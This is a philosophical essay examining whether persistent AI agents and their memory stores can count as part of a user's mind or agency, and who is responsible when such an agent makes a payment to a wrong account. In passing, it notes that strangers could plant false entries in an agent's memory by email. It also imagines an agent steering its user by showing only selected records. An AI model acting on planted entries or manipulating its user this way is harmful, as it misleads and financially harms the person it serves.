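In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert argues that we don't need the extended view:

1. Embedded cognition, on which Otto's notebook only helps his thinking along, explains his behaviour as well as extended cognition does.
2. Extended cognition departs further from what scientists and others already believe about minds.
3. When two theories explain the same facts equally well, we should prefer the one that departs less from what we believe.
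4. So we should prefer embedded cognition.

Supporters of the extended view deny the first premise. They think a notion of belief covering both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook would explain more. Rupert replies that human memory has detailed features that notebooks lack. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally, and then a second list in which everyone has divorced and remarried, so that John is now with Mary. They learn the second list more slowly because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem.

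Rupert's other main example is the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had people learn pairs of words, such as "cow" and "ball". People who made up a sentence linking the two words remembered the pairs better than people who read one written for them. Someone looking up a pair in a notebook would find it equally easily whoever wrote the sentence. Rupert concludes that memories and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that a category loose enough to include both would be of little use to science.

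Clark thinks such details don't matter. An alien who recalled things slightly faster than we do, or with fewer errors, would still have beliefs, as long as the stored information guided its reasoning and choices in roughly the usual way. Chalmers calls the opposite view human chauvinism. Clark also suspects that processes inside the brain differ from each other as much as they differ from processes outside it. For instance, conscious seeing may work quite differently from the unconscious use of vision to guide a hand.

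Clark did concede that notebook entries stay as they are, while the brain reorganises and merges its memories. Agents have narrowed this gap, because their background processes also merge and rewrite entries. They may also show something like negative transfer. For example, if Mira's plumber changes banks, the store may contain two account numbers for him. Both entries resemble her request, so a search may return both, and the model may use the old one.

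But Rupert also asks why such effects are unavoidable in human memory and optional outside it. A developer could have the agent delete the old number whenever a new one arrives, but nobody can delete John and Sally from a person's memory. The resemblance to human memory also creates a problem for the extended view, because each rewriting takes an entry further from anything Mira endorsed.

Agents make the argument from economy stronger, at least for actions. We can already describe what happened with the builder's bill by saying that an assistant kept a record for Mira and acted on it. Calling that record one of Mira's beliefs tells us nothing more about why the payment went wrong. The extended view is more useful for understanding the drive to her sister's house, which her own note helps to explain.

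### Cognitive bloat

If a notebook can hold beliefs, it is hard to say what can't. Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe the worry as cognitive systems "ballooning outward" until they include everything that affects a person's thinking. Rupert's example is a telephone directory service:

1. Suppose constancy, access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief.
2. Otto can always ring directory enquiries, gets an answer easily, and accepts it.
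3. So Otto already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

Adding past endorsement solves this problem, because Otto has never thought about most of those numbers. Rupert argues that it creates another, because conscious endorsement happens inside the head. If an outside record needs that endorsement, the inner person has a special authority, and it seems more natural to say that this person *uses* the record. A supporter can answer that the thesis requires only that some parts of a mind be outside the head, not that they have equal authority. Rupert accepts that this is consistent but thinks it leaves little reason to prefer the extended view. Chalmers would accept any bloat that remains after such limits as surprising but true.

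Agents make bloat worse. Clark excludes Google because people don't accept its results automatically. That reason is harder to apply to an agent, which can combine results from the web and its own store in a single reply. When Mira asks what time the pharmacy closes, she may not know whether the answer came from the web or the store. If she accepts it as she accepts everything else the agent tells her, the closing time meets the same three conditions as her sister's address, and so does every other fact the agent could look up for her.

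Perhaps the person must also have caused the record to exist, as the philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert. Rupert replied in a 2004 footnote that a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke, and this reply applies well to agents. Suppose Mira connects her mailbox with one click, and overnight the agent writes 3,000 notes from old emails. She caused all the notes to exist, but it would be strange to say she woke up with 3,000 new beliefs.

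Supporters of the extended mind therefore have more reason to insist on past endorsement for agents than they had for notebooks.

### Perception, control and sabotage

Chalmers thinks that most objections to the thesis are weak, but he takes one seriously:

1. The mind consists of what happens between perception and action.
2. Otto's notebook is connected to him only through perception and action, since he reads it and writes in it.
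3. So the notebook is outside his mind.

He rejects the first premise, though he admits that this means revising how we ordinarily think. A belief stored outside the body can explain a person's actions much as any other belief can, even if the person has to look it up.

Whether or not that answer works for Otto, the payment to the builder is a problem for Chalmers's narrower version of the thesis, which relies on perception and action. Mira neither read nor typed anything when the agent paid, and she had no direct connection to the agent like the one Diva has to her silicon circuit. Her only link to the payment is that she had earlier connected the bank account and given permission. If that is enough, a standing order at the bank might also be part of her mind.

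Another objection, from Keith Butler, is that outside things are not part of the mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark asks in reply whether the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes if they turned out to have the final say within the brain. Long-term memory is certainly part of the mind, even though it doesn't make decisions. This reply works well for Mira's notes, but Clark was not defending outside parts that make choices. The next section covers those parts and a related argument by Gertler.

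*Memento's Revenge* also discusses Kim Sterelny's point that we share the space where notebooks and other outside records exist with people who may want to deceive us. We have learned to be suspicious of what we perceive, whereas signals within a brain are generally trustworthy. Clark replies that we are often not suspicious at all. People watching a short film can miss large changes to the scene while attending to something else, because they rely on the scene to stay the same. He thinks a record's place in the mind depends on whether the person is actually on guard, so if someone began to tamper with Otto's notebook and Otto grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

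A stranger may be able to plant a false entry in Mira's memory store just by sending her an email, whereas tampering with the notebook requires getting hold of it. If the only test were whether she is on guard against tampering, her notes would count as part of her mind for as long as she ignored this danger. Clark limits that result a little by suggesting that a channel should be as secure as it needs to be in normal circumstances, and a store that accepts facts from anyone who writes to her probably isn't that secure.

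### Harris on the self

Clark and Chalmers suggested that if Otto's mind includes the notebook, then so does Otto himself. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, rejects this with an argument from cases of division. Imagine that surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up remembering her life. They can't both be her, because they are two people. Harris concludes that any plausible theory of personal identity must include a rule against branching: a later person is not the same as an earlier one if someone else also continues the earlier one in the relevant way. The argument then goes:

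1. Once Otto relies on the notebook, there are two candidates for being Otto. One is the biological man with a poor memory, and the other is a hybrid of man and notebook.
2. Both are psychologically continuous with the earlier Otto.
3. So, by the rule against branching, the hybrid is not Otto.

In Harris's view this happens in every supposed case of an extended self, since the hybrid can't exist without the person inside it.

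Harris acknowledges in a footnote that the argument has an awkward consequence. If the rule disqualifies the hybrid, then on the psychological theory it also disqualifies the biological man, so nobody is Otto any more. A defender of the extended self could also question whether there are two individuals. A woman with an artificial hip consists of the hip and the rest of her, but we don't count the rest of her as a second person. Perhaps Otto has likewise just gained a part.

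Some defences of the extended mind do depend on the extended self. Kengo Miyazono argued that any belief in the notebook would belong to the hybrid, not to Otto, and Miljana Milojevic replied that the hybrid *is* Otto. Harris's argument blocks that reply. But Harris also thinks that the best version of the extended mind thesis may not need extended selves, so the notebook could hold some of Otto's beliefs without being part of Otto.

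Agents make it easier to believe in two individuals, the person and the hybrid of person and tool. Otto's notebook does nothing when he puts it down, and a hybrid that exists only while he reads is easy to dismiss. Mira's agent keeps working while she sleeps. Mira had never heard of the builder's supposed account number before the payment, so if anything knew it then, it was the agent or the hybrid.

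### The mutual manipulability test

These arguments tend to end in stalemate because the two sides disagree about what thinking is. The philosopher David Kaplan therefore proposed to ask what it is to be a *part* of something, using a test that his colleague Carl Craver had developed for explanations in biology. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, sets it out. What a component does is part of what makes up an activity if and only if:

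1. it takes place within the space and time that the activity occupies;
2. someone could change the activity by intervening on the component;
3. someone could change what the component does by intervening on the activity.

An intervention must be clean, which means that it affects the second thing only by way of the first.

Kaplan applied the test to a study in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it. Giving people the task changed their eye movements, and the copying slowed when they had to hold their gaze still. So the eye movements seem to be part of remembering the pattern. Gravity fails the test because a change in gravity could affect someone's copying, but no change in the copying affects gravity.

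For Mira's memory store, the result depends on which activity we take as the whole:

| The whole activity | Change the store | Change the activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira finds her way to her sister's house | A wrong address sends her to the wrong street. | If she decides to visit a friend instead, the agent retrieves a different entry. | Passes |
| Mira and her agent pay the builder | A different account number sends the money elsewhere. | If she cancels the building work, the agent never looks the number up. | Passes |
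| Mira's own thinking during the payment | Nothing changes until she hears about it. | If she thinks about something else, the agent still looks the number up. | Fails |

The last two rows are about the same payment. To choose between them, we would already need to know whether the agent's work is part of Mira's thinking, which is what we were using the test to find out.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, make this criticism in general form. The test's first condition requires parthood, so anyone who applies the whole test has to settle the disputed question first. They also object that if an activity can't change without some change in its parts, nobody can intervene on the activity alone. If the test is taken literally, nothing then qualifies as part of thinking, not even anything in the brain. They try a weaker version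 and conclude that experiments can show that something is *not* part of a thinking process but never that it is. To argue that something is part of one, we have to rely on simplicity, explanatory power and similar virtues, which makes Rupert's argument from economy relevant again.

Krickel thinks both problems can be solved but adds another. Leg movements pass the test when someone finds the way out of a maze, but nobody thinks this makes legs part of cognition in any interesting sense. Krickel would therefore also require a cognitive component to be "behavior unspecific" (roughly, not tied to one particular behaviour). A memory store used for visits, bills and birthdays might meet this requirement fairly well. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* instead defends a version of the test in which causes that continuously influence each other can also be parts of a whole. Smart (2022),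 in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, describes five problems for accounts of this type.

A short proposal, *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, applies the test to language models. Researchers would change a model's memory, context or training and see whether the user reasons differently. They would then change the user's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and internal workings change. Because the test gives only a yes or no, the proposal adds a score for how closely the person and system are integrated, using eight dimensions from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. It reports no results.

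Almost any chatbot would pass the first part, as would a conversation with a friend, since a different question gets a different answer and a different answer can change the reader's mind. The test would therefore depend almost entirely on the score, and someone who relies heavily on a separate tool could score just as high. The proposal also treats passing the test as evidence of *causal* coupling in both directions, which opens it to the charge of committing the fallacy Adams and Aizawa identified. Kaplan's approach was supposed to avoid that fallacy. Such measurements could still help show how much people come to depend on their agents.

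### Which agents the objections exclude

Two of these objections would exclude every present-day agent. If perception and action mark the boundary of the mind, anything a user reaches by reading and typing is outside it. If embedded cognition is the better theory, we have no reason to describe any agent as part of its user. Developers could not answer either objection with a better design, short of wiring the agent into the brain. But both objections also exclude Otto's notebook, and neither is decisive, because the first assumes a boundary that the extended mind thesis denies and the second depends on how much one thinks the extended description explains.

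Under a strict requirement of underived content, no memory store written in ordinary language could be part of a person's mind, but the language model's status would remain open. If Harris's argument is right, no agent can be part of the self, though an agent might still be part of the mind. The coupling-constitution objection does not rule anything out by itself.

Bloat and sabotage are serious problems for an agent that fills its store from the web or from strangers' emails, but much less serious for one that keeps only what its user has told it. Even that agent could pay a bill while its user was thinking about something else, and Clark's and Chalmers's replies would not show that the payment was part of her thinking.

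## Can something that acts by itself be part of someone else?

Unlike Otto's notebook, Mira's agent does things that nobody has just asked it to do. Someone who accepts that the notebook is part of Otto's mind may still hesitate to say the same of the agent and Mira's mind, because we usually regard a thing that acts by itself as separate from us.

In *Where is my mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the parity principle and brought up his new robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody has to push. Farkas answers in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* that we can accept an outside part such as Diva's silicon circuit without crediting vacuum cleaners with minds, because the circuit belongs to a creature who already has a mind.

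But that leaves open how we can tell whose part something is. The parity principle gives us some reason to call the agent's planning thinking, since we would call it thinking if someone planned a payment in her head, but it doesn't establish whose thinking it is. The principle also starts from a person confronting a task, and Mira wasn't confronting one when the agent paid the builder.

### Extenders and collaborators

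In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude autonomous systems from what they call cognitive extenders. They define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual thing outside the body that works so closely with a person that it helps her think, and whose benefit disappears when she loses it. She may end up worse off than before she had it if her own ability has declined in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

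They write A for the person and E for the other system, and distinguish four relations. Translation, their own example, shows the differences:

| Notation | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A[E] | One person, extended by E | Mira writes a letter in Italian with a translation program, gives it the easy sentences and corrects what sounds wrong. |
| A + E | Two parties who work together | Mira and a translator each do half of a long document. |
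| A ← E | E takes over from A | A program translates a whole novel while Mira does something else. |
| A with a small E | A has learned from E and no longer needs it | Mira has picked up the program's better phrases and writes without it. |

If Mira knows a little Italian, she and the program together will translate better than either could alone. Two collaborators can also do better together, so a better translation doesn't show whether the program is extending her (A[E]) or collaborating with her (A + E). Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider it crucial that an extender lacks autonomy. The person runs the task, and the program contributes to it.

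The loss test in their definition is less useful for identifying extenders than it seems. If Mira's accountant retired, she would lose the benefit of his help and might find that she had forgotten how to fill in a tax return, but that doesn't make him an extender. Whether something is an extender therefore depends mostly on how closely it works with the person and on who runs the task. A later chapter, *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, likewise describes AI extenders as tightly coupled to their users.

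Some of the extenders that Hernández-Orallo and Vold foresee are hard to square with this. They expect assistants that plan a person's day, and software that the person could ask to find the best possible way to tell someone he is fired. Even if the person decided to fire him, the software would choose how and when to tell him, which is a lot to leave to something without autonomy.

### One system in several roles

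Suppose Mira asks her agent to help with her mother's seventieth birthday. They spend ten minutes on the guest list. She types names, it reminds her of two cousins, she crosses one out, and that reminds her of a neighbour. Then she tells it to book somewhere nice and goes to bed. During the night it compares nineteen restaurants, writes to three and pays a deposit.

The guest list looks like A[E]. The booking looks like A ← E, since nothing Mira thought that night affected it. Yet the program and the memory store were the same throughout. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow for this kind of change when they write that an online translation system can be an outside service or an extension, depending on how closely the user works with it. So a persistent agent can change from one to the other within an evening.

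Agents tend to fit A[E] less well as their tasks get longer. If Mira gives one instruction and the agent takes sixty steps, her thinking is involved in the first step and perhaps the last. If she approved each step, she would stay involved, but the agent would save her little work. People want agents that can carry out long tasks because they don't want to think about every step, and the steps they don't think about are unlikely to count as part of their thinking.

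If Clark and Chalmers are right about other people, though, autonomy alone can't stop something from being part of someone's mind. They suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs can play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto, even though a partner is more autonomous than a notebook. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also accept that a parent may extend a child's mind, although they admit the boundary is sometimes blurry.

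These views are compatible if something has to lack autonomy only in the role it plays in a task, not in everything it can do. Suppose a woman relies on her husband to remember her colleagues' names. When he whispers a name to her at a party, he may be supplying one of her own beliefs. If he then accepts a dinner invitation for both of them without asking her, he has made a decision on her behalf, and it would be odd to call that decision part of her thinking. Mira's agent plays the first role when it gives her a cousin's name and the second when it pays a deposit.

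One might object that the husband has aims of his own and the agent has none. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, for three reasons:

1. Its own activity does not produce it, or even directly affect it.
2. It does not generate its own norms or goals.
3. It is not fully the origin and sustained source of its dealings with its surroundings.

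They prefer to call it an interlocutor automaton, or "a library-that-talks".

The software around the model weakens two of these reasons. A persistent agent's actions today change the records it will use tomorrow, and a timer can start it without a message from anyone. Its goals still come from Mira and the developer.

But Barandiaran and Almendros use "autonomy" in a different sense from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the ordinary engineering sense because it does its task by itself, but it doesn't set its own goals. It still isn't part of its owner, so lacking its own goals isn't enough to make a machine part of its user.

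Acting unprompted doesn't show that something is separate from a person. Her heart beats without her deciding anything, and she doesn't choose her dreams. The agent's night work looks separate because the agent completes a whole task in the world without her involvement.

### Otto's robot

Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts a modified parity principle and agrees that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as a memory. She thinks the mistake lies in an assumption nearly everyone shares, that dispositional beliefs are part of the mind in the first place. If they are, we have to credit people with too much. In a draft called *The Narrow Mind*, she develops the point with a robot:

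1. Otto's notebook affects what he does only by giving him an occurrent belief, which is a belief he currently has in mind. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to the same street as Otto.
2. So the notebook is dispensable in explaining Otto's behaviour, unless a stored belief can also cause behaviour directly, with no occurrent belief in between.
3. Suppose that it can. Otto programs a robot with the notebook's information and takes it along to remind him where he is going. The information he stored now causes the robot's movements directly.
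4. The robot's movements would then seem to be Otto's own behaviour, which is hard to accept.

A defender could require that a person's behaviour involve her own body. Gertler replies that this goes against the spirit of a theory on which there is nothing special about the skin. The requirement would also be hard to state in a way that excluded the robot but included an artificial arm. And involving the person's body wouldn't be enough to make a movement her behaviour. If the robot, acting on information that Otto programmed into it long ago, hit his knee and his leg shot out, his body would have moved because of his stored beliefs, but a knee jerk is a standard example of a movement that isn't behaviour.

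Gertler's first step doesn't apply to the builder's payment. No occurrent belief of Mira's came between the stored account number and the transfer, so we can't leave the record out when we explain where the money went. If that record was one of her beliefs, it caused the transfer directly, and Gertler's question is whether Mira therefore made the transfer.

The best reply is that a person's beliefs cause many events that aren't her actions. Suppose a man remembers that he left the oven on, and the shock makes him drop a cup. His belief caused the cup to fall, but the fall wasn't his action. For something to be his action, the belief has to cause it in the right way, roughly through his control over what he is doing. Philosophers disagree about what that control involves, but they need some such condition even for beliefs inside the head. With that condition, a defender can say that the robot's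 information is Otto's but its movements aren't his actions.

The second step is also open to question. Someone driving home may turn at the usual corner while thinking only about dinner. She seems to act on a stored belief about the route without having it in mind, but the turn is still her own action.

This reply works for Otto's notebook, but it doesn't support counting the payment as Mira's own action. Although she had given general permission, she exercised no control over that transfer when it went out. The driver, by contrast, would brake if a child ran into the road.

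Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, deals with the surplus differently, by assigning the additional beliefs to the hybrid of man and notebook, which Harris calls "Otto+". Otto himself then doesn't have too many beliefs, and one could assign the robot's movements to Otto+ as well. But Otto+ resembles the pair A + E more than the extended person A[E], so this approach gives us a system that includes Mira and her agent, whereas we were trying to show that the agent is part of Mira.

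Gertler's solution is to limit the mind to what is occurrent, meaning the thoughts and experiences a person is having now. Inga's stored memory of the museum's address is then outside her mind, just as Otto's notebook is. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that this would shrink the self to a bundle of passing states and threaten its continuity over time. Gertler replies that a person's thoughts could belong together because one lasting organism produces them, just as cars belong together because they come from the same factory, even though the factory isn't a car.

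That may explain what unites the thoughts, but it also implies, implausibly, that a person has nothing in her mind during dreamless sleep. On this view an agent can't be part of anyone's mind, but neither can a person's knowledge of her own name when she isn't thinking of it. The view therefore gives us no particular reason to treat an agent differently from a memory. The reply about control does distinguish the two, and its consequences are easier to accept.

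### Implants and parts of parts

A legal argument about brain implants supports the opposite conclusion, that AI can become part of a person. Researchers have tried prototypes of such implants in patients with depression. An implant of this kind reads signals from the brain, infers the patient's mood and stimulates the brain to change it, without any conscious input from her. The argument runs:

1. The implant is integrated with the patient's brain and does work that we would call mental if brain tissue did it. So it can be part of her mind.
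2. Her mind is part of her as a person. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights suggests as much, since it protects the integrity of the person in both body and mind.
3. A part of a part of something is a part of that thing.
4. So the implant, with its AI, can be part of the person.

If this is right, it affects her responsibility for what the implant leads her to do and her right to alter its software. It also shows that a machine that acts unprompted can still be part of a person, since the implant does so all day. Someone who rejects the conclusion on principle may have to say that only biological things can be part of a person, which would also exclude an artificial hip.

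The author concedes that a learning implant might be an enclave within the person. It sits inside her and works with her brain, but it communicates with the rest of her only through an interface, and its software develops largely on its own. She may experience the moods it produces as alien. The author still counts it as part of her, comparing it to the unconscious, which is also opaque to her and partly beyond her control.

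The rule that a part of a part is also part of the whole is open to doubt. A violinist's kidney is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the kidney isn't part of the orchestra in any useful sense. The rule works well for regions of space and less well when being a part means having a function in the whole. An implant's location supports counting it as part of a person, since it is inside the body just as the brain is, but the case for an agent on a company's servers rests only on its function.

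Even someone who rejects the extended mind thesis can accept the implant as part of the mind, because it lies within the skull. Accepting Mira's agent as part of her mind requires that thesis. The implant also works by changing the patient's brain, whereas the agent pays a bill by changing a bank balance.

Suppose the implant has little computing power, so it sends its recordings to the cloud at night for analysis. The argument's author thinks the AI in the cloud could still count as part of the person's mind, but sees a possible difficulty. Persons are distinct individuals, so perhaps a mechanism can belong to only one of them at a time, but the cloud may be processing many people's data. The difficulty applies to Mira's agent all the time if its model runs on a company's servers and is also used to answer thousands of other people.

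Gertler considers a simpler case of sharing, in which Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They use one notebook and trust each other's entries as much as their own. If the entries are beliefs, each is a single belief that both twins have. Gertler finds this troubling because a person should have a kind of access to her own mind that others lack, and Ingo can read Otto's beliefs as easily as Otto can.

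Clowes and colleagues worry less about sharing. They describe a system that tells its users about works of art using DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. They think the same database could, in principle, be part of many minds, and that public scrutiny would help keep it accurate. They call such a resource part of the "cognitive commons".

Two people can share a source of facts more easily than something that makes choices. Suppose the builder also has an agent that runs on the same model as Mira's, and the two agents negotiate his bill. If the model were part of both people, part of Mira would be bargaining against her. We can avoid this problem by counting each run of the model as a separate thing, but a run may last only a few seconds, so it is a poor candidate for a constant in anyone's life. Only Mira's memory store both lasts and belongs to her alone.

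### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Farkas imagines a version of Otto who has no notebook and summons a spirit whenever he needs to know something. He asks a question, and the spirit answers aloud. Gertler imagines a woman named Elsa whose demon puts occurrent beliefs into her mind whenever he likes. She once gave him permission to do this because she mistakenly thought he was virtuous.

Gertler argues that the demon meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. He is always there, Elsa gets his messages without effort, she can't help accepting them, and her general permission may count as past endorsement. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. But if Elsa wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, she seems to be wondering about just such a demon, and on their view she would be wrong to think he is outside her.

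When Mira asks a persistent agent for her sister's address, it resembles Farkas's spirit. It is a little closer to the demon when it brings up an old message because it predicts that she will want it, although she can still disagree. Under the parity principle, we can't rule out such a reminder as part of her mind just because she didn't ask for it, since her own memory also brings things up unasked.

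Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect AI extenders to direct people's attention to things they would otherwise overlook, and to suggest words that usually come before a person's more compelling arguments. They warn that the same ability can degenerate into surveillance and manipulation, because an extender that models its user closely can search for the interventions that most improve some measure of her performance. They add that companies' profits and users' mental laziness may lead to designs in which the user loses control.

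Clark and Chalmers's conditions don't cover this danger well, because they concern the records a person retrieves, not how those records are chosen. Suppose Mira is deciding whether to hire the builder again. Her store contains her complaint about a delay and a note that she loves the kitchen he built. Both are true, and she endorsed both. If the agent shows her only the complaint, she may well hire someone else. She might eventually catch a false record, but she is unlikely to notice that the agent left out a true one. Her own memory can be just as one-sided, for instance when she is in a bad mood, but no company can adjust it.

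Some suggestions affect what a person intends as well as what she remembers. Barandiaran and Almendros use the term "midtended" agency for forms of action that go beyond assisted and extended agency. They think a person working with a language model can be closer to forming intentions with it than to using it as a tool. Otto, by contrast, already intended to visit the museum when he opened his notebook, and he used it only to look up where to go.

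Suppose instead that Mira starts a reply to the builder without knowing how annoyed she is. The agent offers a polite but firm draft. She thinks it says just what she meant, and sends it. She may have meant it all along, or reading the draft may have led her to mean it. If the draft had been friendlier, she might have found that she wasn't annoyed at all. The agent did nothing by itself, since she read the draft and sent it, yet it influenced her mind more than when it paid the bill.

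## Who is responsible if the agent is part of the person?

Mira read the polite reply to the builder before she sent it, so she would have to answer for it if it offended him, whoever chose the words. The payment is a harder case because she was doing something else when the agent paid 4,000 euros to a stranger. The builder is still waiting for his money. If the agent is part of Mira, she seems to have made the mistake herself.

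### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew well enough what she was doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of the gym where he works. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem blameworthy. But he may be if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

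John may need to be aware of as many as four things: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may result, and that he could do something else. When the agent paid, Mira was aware of none of these and wasn't even pressing a button. Her position is probably common, since *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents often fail their users in ways the users find hard to notice.

On control, an influential account comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines steering a car to the right without knowing that the steering is broken, so that the car would have gone right whatever he did. He couldn't have gone left. Still, he wanted to turn right and steered that way as usual, so he controlled the turn in the sense that responsibility requires. Fischer calls this guidance control, and it has two parts:

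1. The act comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. "Mechanism" just means the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation. We hold that fixed and ask whether the person would have acted differently in a range of situations where she had good reason to.
2. The mechanism is the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which means really seeing herself as an agent whose choices affect the world. A man whose brain somebody secretly manipulates may respond to reasons perfectly well, but his reasoning isn't his own.

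An agent can respond to reasons to some extent. Mira's agent might have stopped to ask if the builder had billed her for 40,000 euros instead of 4,000. It didn't notice that the account wasn't the builder's, but people miss things too, and one failure doesn't show that a mechanism is unresponsive. Mira might also take responsibility for the agent's routine payments, as she might for her own habit of paying bills on the day they arrive. The payment could then meet both requirements even though she never thought about it.

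This is probably the best argument for calling the payment her own act, but it stretches the idea of ownership. A manager can take responsibility for what her staff decide without their decisions becoming her actions. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and if Mira doesn't know, the change is close to the secret manipulation that Fischer excludes. She took responsibility only for the way the agent paid bills before the change.

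### Janet the recruiter and Anna the architect

Clowes and colleagues think that the choice between the embedded and the extended view can change who answers for a mistake. In their example, a recruitment consultant named Janet assesses candidates with an AI system, which she relies on closely enough for it to meet the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by a trait such as sex or ethnicity. If it is only a tool, attention seems to fall on the developer, whose opaque software influenced Janet's decisions. If it is part of her mind, the decisions came from her own cognitive machinery. We normally hold people responsible for what that machinery produces, so Janet seems responsible.

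They make a similar point about credit with the example of Anna, an architect who works out her designs with computer-aided design software. We credit her and not the software's creators, partly because she is so skilled at coordinating the flow of information between herself and the program.

But we don't need the extended mind to explain why Anna deserves credit for her designs. We credit a photographer with her pictures without saying that the camera is part of her mind. Anna earns the credit through skill and control, which she has whether the software is part of her or a tool. Janet has much less control if she simply accepts the system's ranking, so we can credit Anna without blaming Janet for the bias.

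Janet's case is also less clear-cut than it looks. Even if the system is only a tool, she may be to blame for never asking whether anyone had tested it for bias, just as a driver may be to blame for driving on worn tyres. And the developer can still be to blame if the system is part of Janet. When someone slips a drug into a man's drink and he insults a colleague, the insult comes from his own brain, but we blame whoever drugged him. A developer who puts a bias into Janet's mind has arguably done something worse than selling her a biased tool.

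The extended view also implies that Janet herself is biased, and has not merely made biased decisions, because the system is part of her mind. But this would be a strange kind of prejudice if she would be horrified to discover it and could get rid of it by cancelling a subscription.

### Agents and the unconscious

By default, the law holds people responsible for what originates within them, including desires they never chose. The legal argument that a brain implant's AI can be part of a person therefore implies that if the implant is part of the patient, she is responsible for what it leads her to do, just as she is for what comes from her unconscious.

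Electrical brain stimulation makes some people with Parkinson's disease hypersexual, and they behave inappropriately and out of character. If such a patient breaks the law, the author holds him responsible as long as he could have refrained, because other people have a right not to suffer such behaviour wherever the desire came from. The origin of the desire may matter when a court chooses the sentence, since reprogramming the stimulation might be enough to prevent a repeat.

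The author adds that anyone who claims the benefits of incorporation must also accept its burdens. If a patient wants the law to treat damage to her implant as assault rather than property damage, she can't disown what the implant does.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. The law protects a man's leg as part of him, but we don't blame him if it kicks someone during a seizure. An agent could likewise deserve protection as part of Mira even if she weren't to blame for everything it did.

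The author allows for such cases, since patients who lose control over their behaviour aren't responsible for it. An implant may give a patient a desire, but she can usually still decide not to act on it. The agent's draft reply was similar. Mira could have changed it or thrown it away, so the comparison with the unconscious supports holding her responsible for sending it. But when the agent paid the bill, it carried out the whole act without first giving her an impulse she could resist. Sleepwalking is perhaps the nearest thing in an ordinary mind. We usually excuse what a sleepwalker does, unless he knew he might drive and left the car keys by the bed.

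### Devices that create or undermine a moral agent

In all these cases the person is already a responsible agent. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask whether a device can change that. On the account they adopt, someone is a moral agent only if she can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They describe six people with hypothetical devices, many of which could be built from existing technology.

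| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari has severe borderline personality disorder and very poor impulse control. | A smart shirt that helps her to control impulses | She becomes able to choose freely. |
| Riku can't recognise other people's emotions. | A helmet that detects emotions in faces, movements and voices | He becomes able to take those emotions into account when he deliberates. |
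| Lisa knows what she ought to do, but depression leaves her unmotivated. | A device that monitors her moods and injects chemicals that raise her confidence | She becomes able to act on her decisions. |
| Reko wants help with a busy life. | An app that plans his days and suggests replies to messages | His choices come to result from the app and not from his own will. |
| Jari wants a better memory. | A memory enhancer that sometimes shows him events that never happened | He deliberates on the basis of false beliefs. |
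| Sari is tired of the effort of being good. | A "moral enhancer" that makes demanding decisions for her | She does the right things but loses her own motivation to do them. |

Mari, Riku and Lisa become responsible in an area of life where they weren't before, while Reko, Jari and Sari lose some of the standing they had. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to demand of people what they can no longer do, though it matters whether those people knew the risks when they chose the device.

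Most of us would describe Mari and her shirt as one moral agent, but Reko as a moral agent whom a device is holding back, even though both devices work closely with a person's thinking. Telakivi and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing a cognitive system from an agent. We find the parts of a cognitive system by asking what produces the thinking, but to find the parts of an agent we have to ask who is in control and whether anything is manipulating her. They suggest starting with the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever provides them as part of the agent. On that approach, Mari's shirt is part of her as an agent, but Reko's app is not part of him.

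Keeping the two questions apart is useful because Mira's notes could then be part of her mind even if the software that pays her bills is not part of her as an agent. But if we work backwards and count a device as part of the agent only when it helps her to act responsibly, we can't then use the fact that it is part of her to show that she is responsible. This approach also seems too lenient on the agent, because Reko's own laziness could weaken his control too, yet we wouldn't say it was outside him.

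Credit raises a similar difficulty. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses Theodore, who always has a moral adviser on his phone and accepts its advice without hesitation. Crediting Theodore with the adviser's moral reasoning seems too generous, because he would accept bad advice just as readily. Yet if the adviser is part of his mind, one could argue that the reasoning is his own.

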